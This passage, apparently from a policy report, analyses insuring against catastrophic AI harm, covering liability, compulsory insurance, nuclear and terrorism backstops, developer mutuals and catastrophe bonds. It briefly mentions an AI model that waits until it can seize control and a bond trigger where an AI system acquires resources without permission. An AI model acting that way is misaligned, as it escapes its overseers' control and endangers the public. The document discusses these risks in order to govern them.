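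Legislators have also concentrated on this kind of harm. California lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, and it bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously. The AI-LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do address catastrophic risk, by requiring safety frameworks and incident reports. None of the laws and bills that Ramakrishnan lists would make a developer pay for a catastrophe that it risked but did not cause.

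## Compulsory insurance and its effect on safety

Under liability alone, a developer pays only after a disaster, which it may not expect ever to happen. If the law required developers to insure against the damages they might owe, they would pay premiums every year, and their insurers would have a financial reason to supervise them.

### Turning possible damages into a premium

An insurance mandate achieves little unless developers are also liable for harm, because a liability policy pays only what the policyholder legally owes. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 billion accident. If the developer were certain to have to pay for the accident, an insurer would expect $20 million a year in claims and charge somewhat more. If victims could prove negligence in only one case out of four, expected claims would fall to $5 million, though the accident would be just as likely.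 If the developer were not liable at all, the policy would cost almost nothing and would not improve safety.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes combining mandatory insurance with strict liability for events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, so insurers would not also have to cover its suppliers and customers for the same accident.

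The premium is also based on the insurer's estimate of the risk instead of the developer's. A founder who puts the chance of the accident at 1 in 10,000 would calculate an expected cost of $200,000 a year, but still has to pay the insurer's $20 million premium. Trout expects such gaps to be common.

A mandate can also help when a developer would otherwise be judgment-proof, but how much it helps depends on the developer's wealth. A $2 billion policy would make a large difference to victims of a start-up with $100 million, but it would add very little to the $131 billion that Anthropic already has. For the richest developers, a mandate of this size has to work mainly through the insurer's pricing and supervision.

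### An insurer's tools and moral hazard

Insurance can also make a developer less careful. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and halves the risk of the $2 billion accident, which lowers expected damages by $10 million a year. An uninsured developer that could afford the damages would buy the safeguard, but a fully insured developer with a fixed premium would not, because the insurer would get the whole saving. This problem is called moral hazard, and insurers have several ways to limit it.

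Mandatory insurance can improve safety most directly through risk-based premiums. Suppose an insurer offers a $10 million discount to any developer that adopts a particular safeguard. Developers will buy the safeguard if it costs less than the discount. But the insurer has to know roughly how much the safeguard reduces the risk, and to check that developers use it.

A deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, requires less knowledge but gives little incentive to prevent rare disasters. With a $200 million deductible, halving the risk saves the developer only $1 million a year. The deductible would have to exceed $1 billion, half the cover, for the safeguard to pay for itself.

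Inspections let the insurer see what the policyholder is doing. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study of American drivers who let insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer.

Insurers can also make cover conditional on certain precautions. To do this, they need only good reason to think each precaution is worth having, not an exact price for it. Under a mandate this is a strong power, because a developer that no insurer will cover cannot legally operate.

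Exclusions, the clauses that list losses a policy does not cover, protect the insurer but can harm safety. They leave the risk with the policyholder, which has a reason to be careful only if it could pay for the loss. If a policy excludes a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, neither the insurer nor the developer has much financial reason to prevent it. Insurers already use exclusions for AI, and Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, calls for government action to build a stronger AI insurance market.

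Insurers can also pay for safety research, as American car insurers did when they developed crash tests. Suppose $30 million of research would lower expected claims by $10 million at each of four developers. An insurer that covers all four would gain $10 million by funding it, but an insurer that covers only one would lose $20 million. Competition among insurers can therefore discourage research, especially if a rival can wait until a client becomes safer and then offer it a lower premium.

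### When insurance reduces harm

The evidence on whether these tools outweigh moral hazard is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a study by Cohen and Dehejia that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. The paper also reports that insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm.

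Trout explains such differences in two steps. The first is to ask how badly companies' incentives were distorted before they had insurance. If a company already takes the right amount of care, insurance can only make its behavior worse. Trout argues that frontier developers have plenty of room to improve because they are racing for market share, their safety research benefits rivals that did not pay for it, and a disaster at one company would damage the reputation of all.

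Whether insurers have the means and the motive to correct those incentives depends on their clients, the risk and the type of insurer. They make more effort with a few large clients than with many small ones, and industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention. Insurers that cover rare catastrophes also have to study causes in advance, because they cannot afford to wait for claims before adjusting their prices. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which belong to their policyholders, have the best record.

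From this, Trout draws a contrast between two kinds of mandate.

| | Mandate likely to fail | Mandate Trout recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small and frequent ones | Specific catastrophic risks |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | None for risks such as biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure |
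| Who may provide it | Any insurer, including the developer's own | Financially strong insurers that the developer does not own |

The ban on self-owned insurers matters because many large companies, including Google and Microsoft, have a "pure captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent. If a captive could satisfy the mandate, the company would pay premiums to its own subsidiary, and the insurer would answer to the managers it was supposed to check.

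Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic AI risk at premiums of 6–10% of the maximum payout. Ignoring overheads, an insurer charging that much would break even if it had to pay in full once every 10 to 17 years. Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would then have to encourage developers to form a mutual, or make insurers offer cover together through a joint underwriting association. Trout prefers the mutual because it should charge less and invest more in safety.

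Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI agents and, as Fortune (2025) reported, has created a standard for adopting them. Compulsory insurance would probably bring such companies more business, so Trout has an interest in the answer. But Trout finished the research before joining AIUC, which did not fund it.

The evidence from pollution supports Trout's focus on large risks, but storage tanks leak often enough for insurers to learn which tanks are dangerous. Nuclear power is a closer precedent for catastrophic AI risk, because accidents are rare and the worst of them would cost more than any operator could pay.

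### How the United States insures nuclear power

In the early days of nuclear power, American utilities largely refused to build plants without affordable insurance, and insurers did not offer it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped liability, made insurance compulsory and had the government cover losses above the private insurance. Operators now cover most of those losses themselves, in two layers.

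The first layer is $500 million of private insurance for each reactor site, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants. The requirement rose from $450 million in January 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society. The law, as reproduced by OpenJurist, ties the first layer for large reactors to the most that private insurers will offer. The law is less strict than Trout about who provides the money, since it also accepts self-insurance.

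The whole industry funds the second layer. If damage exceeds the first $500 million, operators owe an equal share of the rest for each large reactor in the country, up to about $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 such reactors, so this layer can raise about $15 billion. Operators pay these "retrospective premiums" only after an accident, in annual installments. With a surcharge for legal costs, the two layers total just over $16 billion, which is also the limit on the industry's liability.

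In a $5 billion accident, for example, the damaged plant's insurance would pay the first $500 million. Reactor operators would split the remaining $4.5 billion, paying about $47 million per reactor, whether or not they had anything to do with the accident.

In principle, this gives operators a reason to watch one another, but a weak one. If another company's plant had a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a worst-case accident, the expected cost to the owner of a single reactor would be $158,000 a year, and it would not be worth spending more than that to make the other plant safe. Congress introduced retrospective premiums in 1975, but as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* acknowledges, operators did not set up an effective system for policing themselves until after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. This is a bad sign for Friedman's plan to make AI developers share one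 another's unpaid damages, which relies on a similar payment after the event.

### The inspectors and the insurance pool

Three Mile Island led to a public and regulatory backlash that hurt every operator, including the careful ones. The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. The industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures only INPO members and uses the inspections to set premiums. INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but when one plant owner ignored its warnings, INPO took them to the owner's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

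INPO's power depended partly on the NRC, which could revoke a license. Operators also used their influence over one another to hide problems. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and the case began to reveal damaging information about both companies. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

NEIL is also an imperfect model for AI, because it mainly insures operators against their own losses, such as damage to a plant, which they already have good reason to prevent. The first layer of cover for harm to the public comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies with a monopoly on it. ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those it considers riskier. Its ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with INPO's private safety index, so ANI seems able to distinguish safer plants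 from more dangerous ones.

The pool also estimated the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of operation per reactor. The government's latest estimate was once in 20,000 years. With 95 reactors, the insurers' figure would mean an accident every four years, and the government's would mean one every 210 years. A 1992 study of the accident record found the insurers' figure more accurate.

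Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90%, and gives insurers much of the credit. Their share is hard to determine because regulation and engineering also improved. American Nuclear Insurers had also been insuring operators for two decades when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

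### Harm above the limit

Weil objects to the nuclear model mainly because nobody in the industry pays for harm above the limit, so liability gives nobody a reason to prevent it. Suppose the United States also limited AI developers' liability to $16 billion. A developer with Anthropic's assets would then expect to pay $32 million instead of $262 million for the 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example.

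Trout's 2024 paper defends a limit on liability with three arguments. First, bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay, so compulsory insurance with a liability limit well above the company's assets would make it pay more than it does now. Second, premiums would be prohibitive without a limit. Third, raising the limit far above $200 billion would probably make developers reduce their activity rather than take more care.

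The first reply is right for small companies but harder to apply to large ones. A limit of $200 billion would exceed Anthropic's assets, but Trout's later article estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most around $20 billion. If the government set the limit there, Anthropic would owe less than it does today. As for the third reply, society may want a developer to do less if its plans are too dangerous to insure.

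*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) proposes compulsory insurance without limiting developers' liability, so they would remain liable for harm above their cover. Weil concedes that premiums would still not reflect the most extreme catastrophes, because these would bankrupt the insurer too. The proposal would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out.

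Weil also expects insurance against smaller disasters to reduce the risk of larger ones, because better security, containment and monitoring help prevent both. Weil's example is a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which safeguards were weak and containment failed. The same failures could occur in a far worse case. Weil's argument is plausible for theft and misuse, but less so for a model that waits until it can seize control.

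### What cyber insurers did

The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff expect AI insurance to do little for safety, because cyber insurance has done little for security. According to Trout's two articles, Schwarcz and Wolff found that cyber insurers struggled to judge how well each client protected itself, so premiums depended mostly on easily checked facts, such as the client's size and industry. A company that improved its security might therefore save very little.

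Some insurers made it harder for clients to learn from attacks. After a breach, they provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings might help victims prove negligence. This lowered expected damages but left the client more exposed to the next attack.

In reply, Trout points out that cyber insurance is profitable. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, American insurers paid out only 32.4% of premiums in claims. This shows that insurers protected their own finances, partly by limiting or excluding catastrophic losses, but not that their clients became more secure.

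Trout's more recent evidence is stronger. Cyber insurers now scan clients' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they agree on requiring certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could similarly attack a model to find its weaknesses. Trout is also right that even crude premiums discourage dangerous activity if they rise with its scale, but a developer could then lower its premium only by scaling back that activity.

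Strict liability would remove much of the reason to hide evidence, since victims would not have to prove carelessness. Trout compares this with workers' compensation, which from the 1910s made American employers liable for injuries regardless of fault. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though machinery and working conditions also changed.

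Under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry might prefer low safety standards. Courts often judge care by what is normal in an industry, so safety research that raised the norm could make every client easier to sue. Trout's case for a monopoly insurer therefore depends heavily on strict liability, which American law does not clearly apply to AI developers.

### A mutual for frontier developers

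In September 2026, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist proposed in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual. The mutual would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pay for shared research. The three argue that courts are too slow for this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in expert investigations. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, so the conflict of interest applies to them as well.

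A mutual differs from a pure captive because no single developer controls it. But Trout and colleagues classify the version they propose as a "group captive", and with only four or five members, its board might consist entirely of competing developers. These developers could agree to keep standards low. They might also refuse to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model, although independent inspectors could reduce that problem. Competitors can still cooperate, and Oxford Law Blogs points out that many of the largest American law firms insure one another through mutuals.

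A new mutual would also start with little money. If four developers each paid a premium of $100 million a year, the mutual would take five years to collect enough for one $2 billion claim. To cover a claim before then, members would have to put in capital at the start or promise to pay after an accident.

Antitrust law is less of an obstacle than developers might fear. Trout notes that the McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse to admit a competitor.

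Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposes a smaller role for the industry's pool. Each frontier developer would have to buy private liability insurance, the pool would cover recurring losses that are not catastrophic, and the federal government would reinsure the most extreme losses. This would make the pool easier to finance but give developers less reason to police one another's catastrophic risks.

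### Insurers or auditors

Legislators have so far shown more interest in auditors than in insurers. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program that lets the state approve up to five such organizations, whose certification would help a company defend itself in court. Virginia is studying the idea. A California bill, SB 813, would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits, but it failed.

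None of these measures requires developers to carry insurance, and neither do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Weil thinks this is a mistake, because an auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, whereas an insurer that approves a dangerous developer has to pay for the harm. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest as these auditors before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could choose the agency that rated their securities most generously.

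Supporters of auditing often cite Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products and which charges manufacturers for testing. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894 because they were paying for electrical fires. Manufacturers can pay for its tests today because the people injured by a faulty appliance are usually the ones who bought it, so buyers want a reliable mark. Much of the harm from frontier AI, however, would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer.

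Developers would choose and pay their insurers too, however, and a careless insurer might not lose money for a long time. An insurer that charged $10 million a year for the policy in the first example, half the expected claims, would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without paying a claim. By then, its managers could have collected their bonuses and left. Strict capital requirements would help, as would Trout's rule that only insurers with a high financial rating may provide the cover.

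Weil argues that Congress could add compulsory insurance to the FRONTIER Act with an amendment, because the bill already provides for licensed verifiers and federal oversight. To have much effect, the amendment would also have to settle when a developer is liable. Otherwise, insurers would charge for legal uncertainty as well as for the danger of the technology, and a developer could not reduce the charge for legal uncertainty by making its models safer.

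## How much AI loss insurers and governments can cover

Requiring developers to buy insurance works only if someone is willing to sell it. Insurers turn away risks they cannot price and risks that could bankrupt them.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers look for four conditions. They must be able to estimate how likely a loss is. They need many policyholders whose losses are roughly independent, so that they don't all claim at once. The largest possible loss must be small enough for the insurer to pay, and the premium must be low enough for customers to accept.

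The industry's standard checklist for deciding whether a risk is insurable, which the actuary Baruch Berliner published in 1982, has nine criteria. The Geneva Association, the insurers' research body, found in a 2025 assessment that generative AI fails three of them outright, including the size of the maximum loss and the insurer's ability to see what its client is doing (cited in Allen's paper for the Washington think tank CSIS). But AI losses differ so much that a single verdict on all of them is not very informative.

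| Condition | Injury claim over a chatbot | $1 trillion cyberattack through one widely used model | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimable probability | Increasingly, as claims accumulate | Barely, since nothing like it has happened | No, expert estimates differ a hundredfold |
| Independent losses | Mostly | No | No |
| Limited size | Yes | No | No |
| Affordable premium | Probably | No | No premium could fund a payout |

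Even the chatbot claim is not perfectly suited to insurance. The AI losses Allen lists range from the 812 Canadian dollars a chatbot cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, so insurers have no typical claim on which to base a price. Millions of people also use the same model, and a harmful tendency in it could injure many of them. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction.

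The cyberattack is hard to insure mainly because many businesses depend on the same few models. According to Trout and colleagues, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of policyholders at once. They accept that no institution can insure against extinction but, like Weil, think that covering smaller disasters may help prevent it.

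### Why pooling fails when losses coincide

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year, or $100,000 per company.

If the losses are independent, about ten companies will claim in a typical year, and the chance of more than 20 claims is below 0.2%. An insurer with $200 million can therefore pay every claim in nearly every year. If investors supply half of that money and want an 8% return on it, the premium is about $108,000 per company.

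Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and the only danger is a defect that hits every one of them. The insurer's expected payout is still $100 million a year, but it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other. With $200 million, it could pay two cents on the dollar. To pay in full, it would need $10 million for each company, the same amount each company would have to set aside if it had no insurance. If investors still want an 8% return, the premium rises to about $830,000 per company, more than eight times the expected loss.

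Most real risks lie between these extremes. If *σ* is the standard deviation of one company's loss (a measure of how far it typically strays from the average), *n* the number of companies and *ρ* the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the average loss is

*σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)*

In the example, *σ* is about $995,000. The table shows how far pooling reduces it.

| Correlation | 1 company | 1,000 companies | 1 million companies |
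|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $995,000 | $31,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | $995,000 | $316,000 | $315,000 |
| 1 | $995,000 | $995,000 | $995,000 |

If clients' losses have a correlation of even 0.1, going from 1,000 clients to a million barely reduces an insurer's risk per client. An insurer of AI users would gain more from having clients who rely on different models than from having more clients.

### Capital and plausible losses

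Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, had roughly $700 billion of capital worldwide in 2025. American property and casualty insurers had about $1.1 trillion, though both totals include some of the same companies. A disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, at $125 billion, would use up almost a fifth of the reinsurers' capital. The loss from a $1 trillion cyberattack would exceed all of it, and a loss the size of Covid-19's $16 trillion cost to the United States would be more than 20 times the reinsurers' capital.

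Insurers also need their capital to cover hurricanes, fires and car accidents, so they will commit only a small part of it to AI. Trout and colleagues expect catastrophes costing in the low tens of billions of dollars to strain the private market, and consider much larger ones nearly uninsurable without government support.

The premium would be a problem even if the capital existed. A 0.2% annual chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. But to be able to pay in full, an insurer would need more than $900 billion from investors, and if they required an 8% return, the premium would be about $76 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), so the premium would be more than twice its revenue for the year if the second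 half matched the first.

### The market in late 2026

Many insurers are preparing to stop covering AI in ordinary business policies. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available to American insurers in January 2026. Allen reports that more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions and that state regulators have approved over 80% of requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI in a lawsuit. Not every insurer will use the exclusions it has secured. AIG, for example, has no current plans to do so.

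Older policies often cover AI without mentioning it. Trout and colleagues attribute over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents to this "silent coverage", which insurers have not charged for. Excluding AI from policies leaves clients less protected, but makes it less likely that one AI failure will bankrupt insurers that never knew they were covering it.

Specialist policies are filling a small part of the gap. Since 2018, Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold cover that pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed standard. Armilla offers up to $25 million per client and AIUC up to $50 million. OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover, which is 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

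Allen fears that businesses will hold back from using AI they cannot insure. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think this fear is exaggerated, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market should develop, as one did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues think businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers pool their data and agree on standards. Even if all of them are right about everyday business losses, a trillion-dollar loss would be no easier to insure.

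Anthropic acknowledged the limit in the prospectus it filed for its share sale on October 26, 2026. The company warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It added that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus, so the warning is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with what insurers are doing.

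### How the terrorism backstop works

A government backstop is a public promise to cover losses above what private insurance pays. The United States created one for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when reinsurers withdrew and major construction projects stalled for lack of cover. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP), insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, and the Treasury shares the losses from any attack that it certifies. The terms that Congress set in 2019 are:

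1. **Trigger.** The Treasury pays only if the industry's insured losses for the year exceed $200 million.
2. **Deductible.** Each insurer first pays losses equal to 20% of its premiums from the previous year in the lines of business that the program covers.
3. **Shared losses.** Above the deductible, the Treasury pays 80% and the insurer 20%.
4. **Cap.** Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the Treasury nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more.
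5. **Recovery.** The Treasury can recover its payments later through a surcharge on commercial policyholders, and sometimes must.

For example, an insurer with $5 billion of relevant premiums and $6 billion of losses would pay the first $1 billion of those losses and a fifth of the remaining $5 billion. In total, the insurer would pay $2 billion and the Treasury $4 billion.

The government must recover money when insurers' own payments fall short of an amount based on the industry's total deductibles. If that amount were $50 billion, and insurers had paid $20 billion and the Treasury $30 billion, the government would have to collect $42 billion, or 140% of what it had spent.

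The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program (TRIP) would cover little of the loss from an AI disaster. It covers cyberattacks only if the Treasury certifies them as terrorism, so it would pay nothing for an accident. Even after a certified attack costing $1 trillion, the program's $100 billion annual cap would leave at least nine-tenths of the loss unpaid.

Allen wants any AI backstop to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who certifies them. Vague terms can lead to long disputes. The drug company Merck and its insurers, for example, fought over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, and did not settle until January 2024.

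### Layers of cover for AI

Stetler's plan for AI would also have the government cover losses above what private insurers cover, but it adds the industry pool described earlier, which would cover only non-catastrophic losses. Besides terrorism and nuclear insurance, Stetler draws on federal crop insurance, flood reinsurance and medical malpractice cover. The safety conditions for taking part could change as the technology changes.

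Allen would also use the industry's money to cover catastrophes, following a sketch by Trout and colleagues. Private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million of losses, an industry pool would cover losses above that up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and the government would cover the rest. If the pool held $20 billion, taxpayers would pay nothing for a $10 billion disaster but about 98% of the losses from a $1 trillion one.

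The federal government could probably afford a trillion-dollar loss, which is about 3% of American GDP. Congress spent more than four times as much on relief during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government can borrow far more than any insurer and spread the cost over decades of taxes. But a $16 trillion loss would be more than half of GDP, and a disaster of that size would also shrink the economy that the government taxes. Trout (2024) points out that governments are as judgment-proof as companies when the risk is existential.

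### Making insurers cost hypothetical disasters

To set the size of these layers, officials need estimates of losses that have never occurred. Carpenter's August 2026 proposal would extend one of TRIP's existing methods to severe AI risks. Each year, the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office describes an imaginary terrorist attack in detail, such as one that combines bombings with cyberattacks on data centers. Insurers must then estimate how much the attack would cost them.

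In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) explain that scenarios matter as much as estimates because analysts tend to expect only the kinds of disaster that have already happened, and so may never assign a probability to a new kind. The paper proposes inventing and refining scenarios systematically, then estimating how likely and how costly each would be.

The Treasury's exercise would supply only part of the information needed to set a risk charge, because insurers would estimate the loss from a scenario but not its probability. An insurer that had excluded AI from all its policies might also truthfully report a loss of zero, so the Treasury would have to ask about total damage as well as insured damage. One scenario a year is slow for a technology that changes within months, though even a few careful estimates would help officials decide how large an industry pool should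 be.

### When a backstop subsidizes danger

TRIP charges insurers nothing in advance for the Treasury's promise to share their losses. Any later surcharge falls on commercial policyholders generally, so under the same rules for AI, businesses unconnected to AI, such as hardware stores, could help pay for a developer's mistake. Trout and colleagues warn that TRIP works as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

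Carpenter views TRIP more favorably, noting that it covers losses only up to a point and so leaves insurers with "skin in the game". But the incentive to prevent large losses is weak. Once an insurer has met its deductible, preventing another dollar of damage saves it only 20 cents, or nothing if losses are above the cap.

A free government backstop for AI could weaken developers' incentives much further. Suppose four developers share the $20 billion pool equally, and the law ends their liability for anything above it. If a developer with $131 billion had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the amount it would expect to pay would fall from $262 million to about $11 million, which covers its own insurance layer and its quarter of the pool. The government would take on about $2 billion of expected losses without charging developers for it.

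Allen argues that a government backstop would cost nothing if private insurers turn out to be able to cover AI losses, because it would never pay out. But a guarantee can create moral hazard even if it never pays out. Insurers' refusal to cover a model may also be a useful warning that the model is too dangerous to release.

The case for a backstop is stronger for businesses that only use AI. Trout and colleagues estimate that a disaster with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if insurers suddenly stopped covering AI everywhere. A backstop could prevent that panic while leaving the developer at fault liable.

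If the government covers developers, it can charge each of them for the expected losses the government takes on, about $2 billion a year in this example. Trout would have the government indemnify developers directly rather than reinsure their insurers, so that the companies that create the danger pay the risk-based fee themselves. Stetler's safety conditions would be easier to apply than a fee, because officials would only have to decide whether a developer qualified. But a developer that barely qualified would get the same free protection as the safest one.

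## Catastrophe bonds and the World Bank pandemic bond

Insurers have too little capital to cover a trillion-dollar AI disaster, but pension funds, hedge funds and other investors have far more. Insurers already pass some of their hurricane and earthquake risk to such investors by selling catastrophe bonds, and AI developers could do the same with AI risk.

### How a catastrophe bond works

Suppose a developer, the bond's sponsor, wants $100 million of cover for three years.

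1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company that exists only to hold the money.
2. Investors buy $100 million of bonds from this company, which puts the money into safe assets such as Treasury bills. These assets are the collateral.
3. Every year the developer pays investors a coupon of, say, 12%, or $12 million. They also receive the interest on the collateral.
4. If a defined event called the trigger occurs, the company uses some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and investors lose that amount.
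5. If three years pass without a trigger, investors get their $100 million back.

The coupon works like an insurance premium. An insurer might go bankrupt before it pays a claim, while a bond's collateral is set aside from the start. But a bond needs a dollar of collateral for every dollar of cover. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies with independent losses, an insurer could cover up to $10 billion of claims with $200 million, while bonds would tie up the full $10 billion.

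### Triggers and basis risk

The contract has to define exactly what releases the money. There are three main types of trigger.

| Trigger | What would release the money | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual losses | A court orders the developer to pay damages above a set sum | The payout matches the loss | Victims and investors may wait years |
| Measured event | An AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources without permission | Fast payment | The event may be a poor guide to the damage |
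| Industry-wide total | All losses from AI in a year exceed a set sum | Nobody has to prove which developer was responsible | Investors can lose money because of another developer's accident |

Basis risk is the chance that the loss and the payout do not match. Suppose a bond pays $100 million if an AI-assisted cyberattack cuts off power to a million homes for a day. An attack that cut off 900,000 would trigger no payout, though it might do almost as much damage. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, point to the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty security update crashed computers around the world in 2024, as evidence that measured triggers can diverge from real losses.

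Measured triggers work well for some natural disasters. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger depended mainly on the earthquake's magnitude, according to the Center for Global Development, a think tank.

An industry-wide trigger could weaken each developer's incentive to be careful. If five developers each had a $100 million bond with the same trigger, one developer's disaster would make the investors in all five bonds lose their money. Investors would then have little reason to charge the safest developer less.

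### Reti and Weil's proposal for AI bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, which Reti and Weil published in AI Frontiers in January 2026, proposes that frontier developers sponsor catastrophe bonds, either voluntarily or as a condition of a license. Each developer would pay a base coupon plus a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index. Independent assessors would calculate this index from safety tests and audits, so a developer could lower its coupon by becoming safer.

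Reti and Weil leave the choice of trigger to the market but suggest that early bonds might combine two triggers. A measured event would freeze the collateral, and a court would later decide whether the developer was liable and release the money.

They estimate the coupon as

*coupon = L + m × L*

where *L* is the share of their money that investors expect to lose each year and *m* is a "risk multiple" that rewards them for bearing the risk. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5. For AI, Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10–14%.

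They think five large developers might each pay about $10 million a year. At those coupons, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. They call this a floor and think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

Even $500 million is only a third of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, and half of the $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophic event under California's SB 53. It would cover 0.05% of a $1 trillion loss, or 0.5% if the market grew to $5 billion.

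The incentive would be small too. If a developer with $100 million of cover improved its safety enough to cut its coupon from 14% to 10%, it would save $4 million a year, too little to pay for the $200 million safeguard in Weil's earlier example. With $10 billion of cover, it would save $400 million a year, but five such developers would need $50 billion from investors, ten times the most that Reti and Weil expect the market to reach within years.

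### The World Bank's bond for pandemics

Investors have already tried insuring a new kind of catastrophe in this way. The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people, and foreign help came late. According to World Health Organization (WHO) estimates quoted by the Center for Global Development, the cost of an effective response rose from $5 million in the first month to $490 million four months later.

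In response, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which was supposed to send money to poor countries early in an outbreak. In June 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of three-year bonds and $105 million of swaps, contracts that transferred the same risk. Japan and Germany funded the premiums, according to the World Bank (2017). The table combines the Bank's terms with the modeled losses from *IBRD CAR 111-112*, a record of the deal by the trade publication Artemis.

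| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds sold | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps sold | $50 million | $55 million |
| Diseases covered | Flu, coronaviruses | Coronaviruses, Ebola and related viruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo fever |
| Coupon above LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate | 6.5% | 11.1% |
| Expected loss per year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
| Largest possible loss from a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

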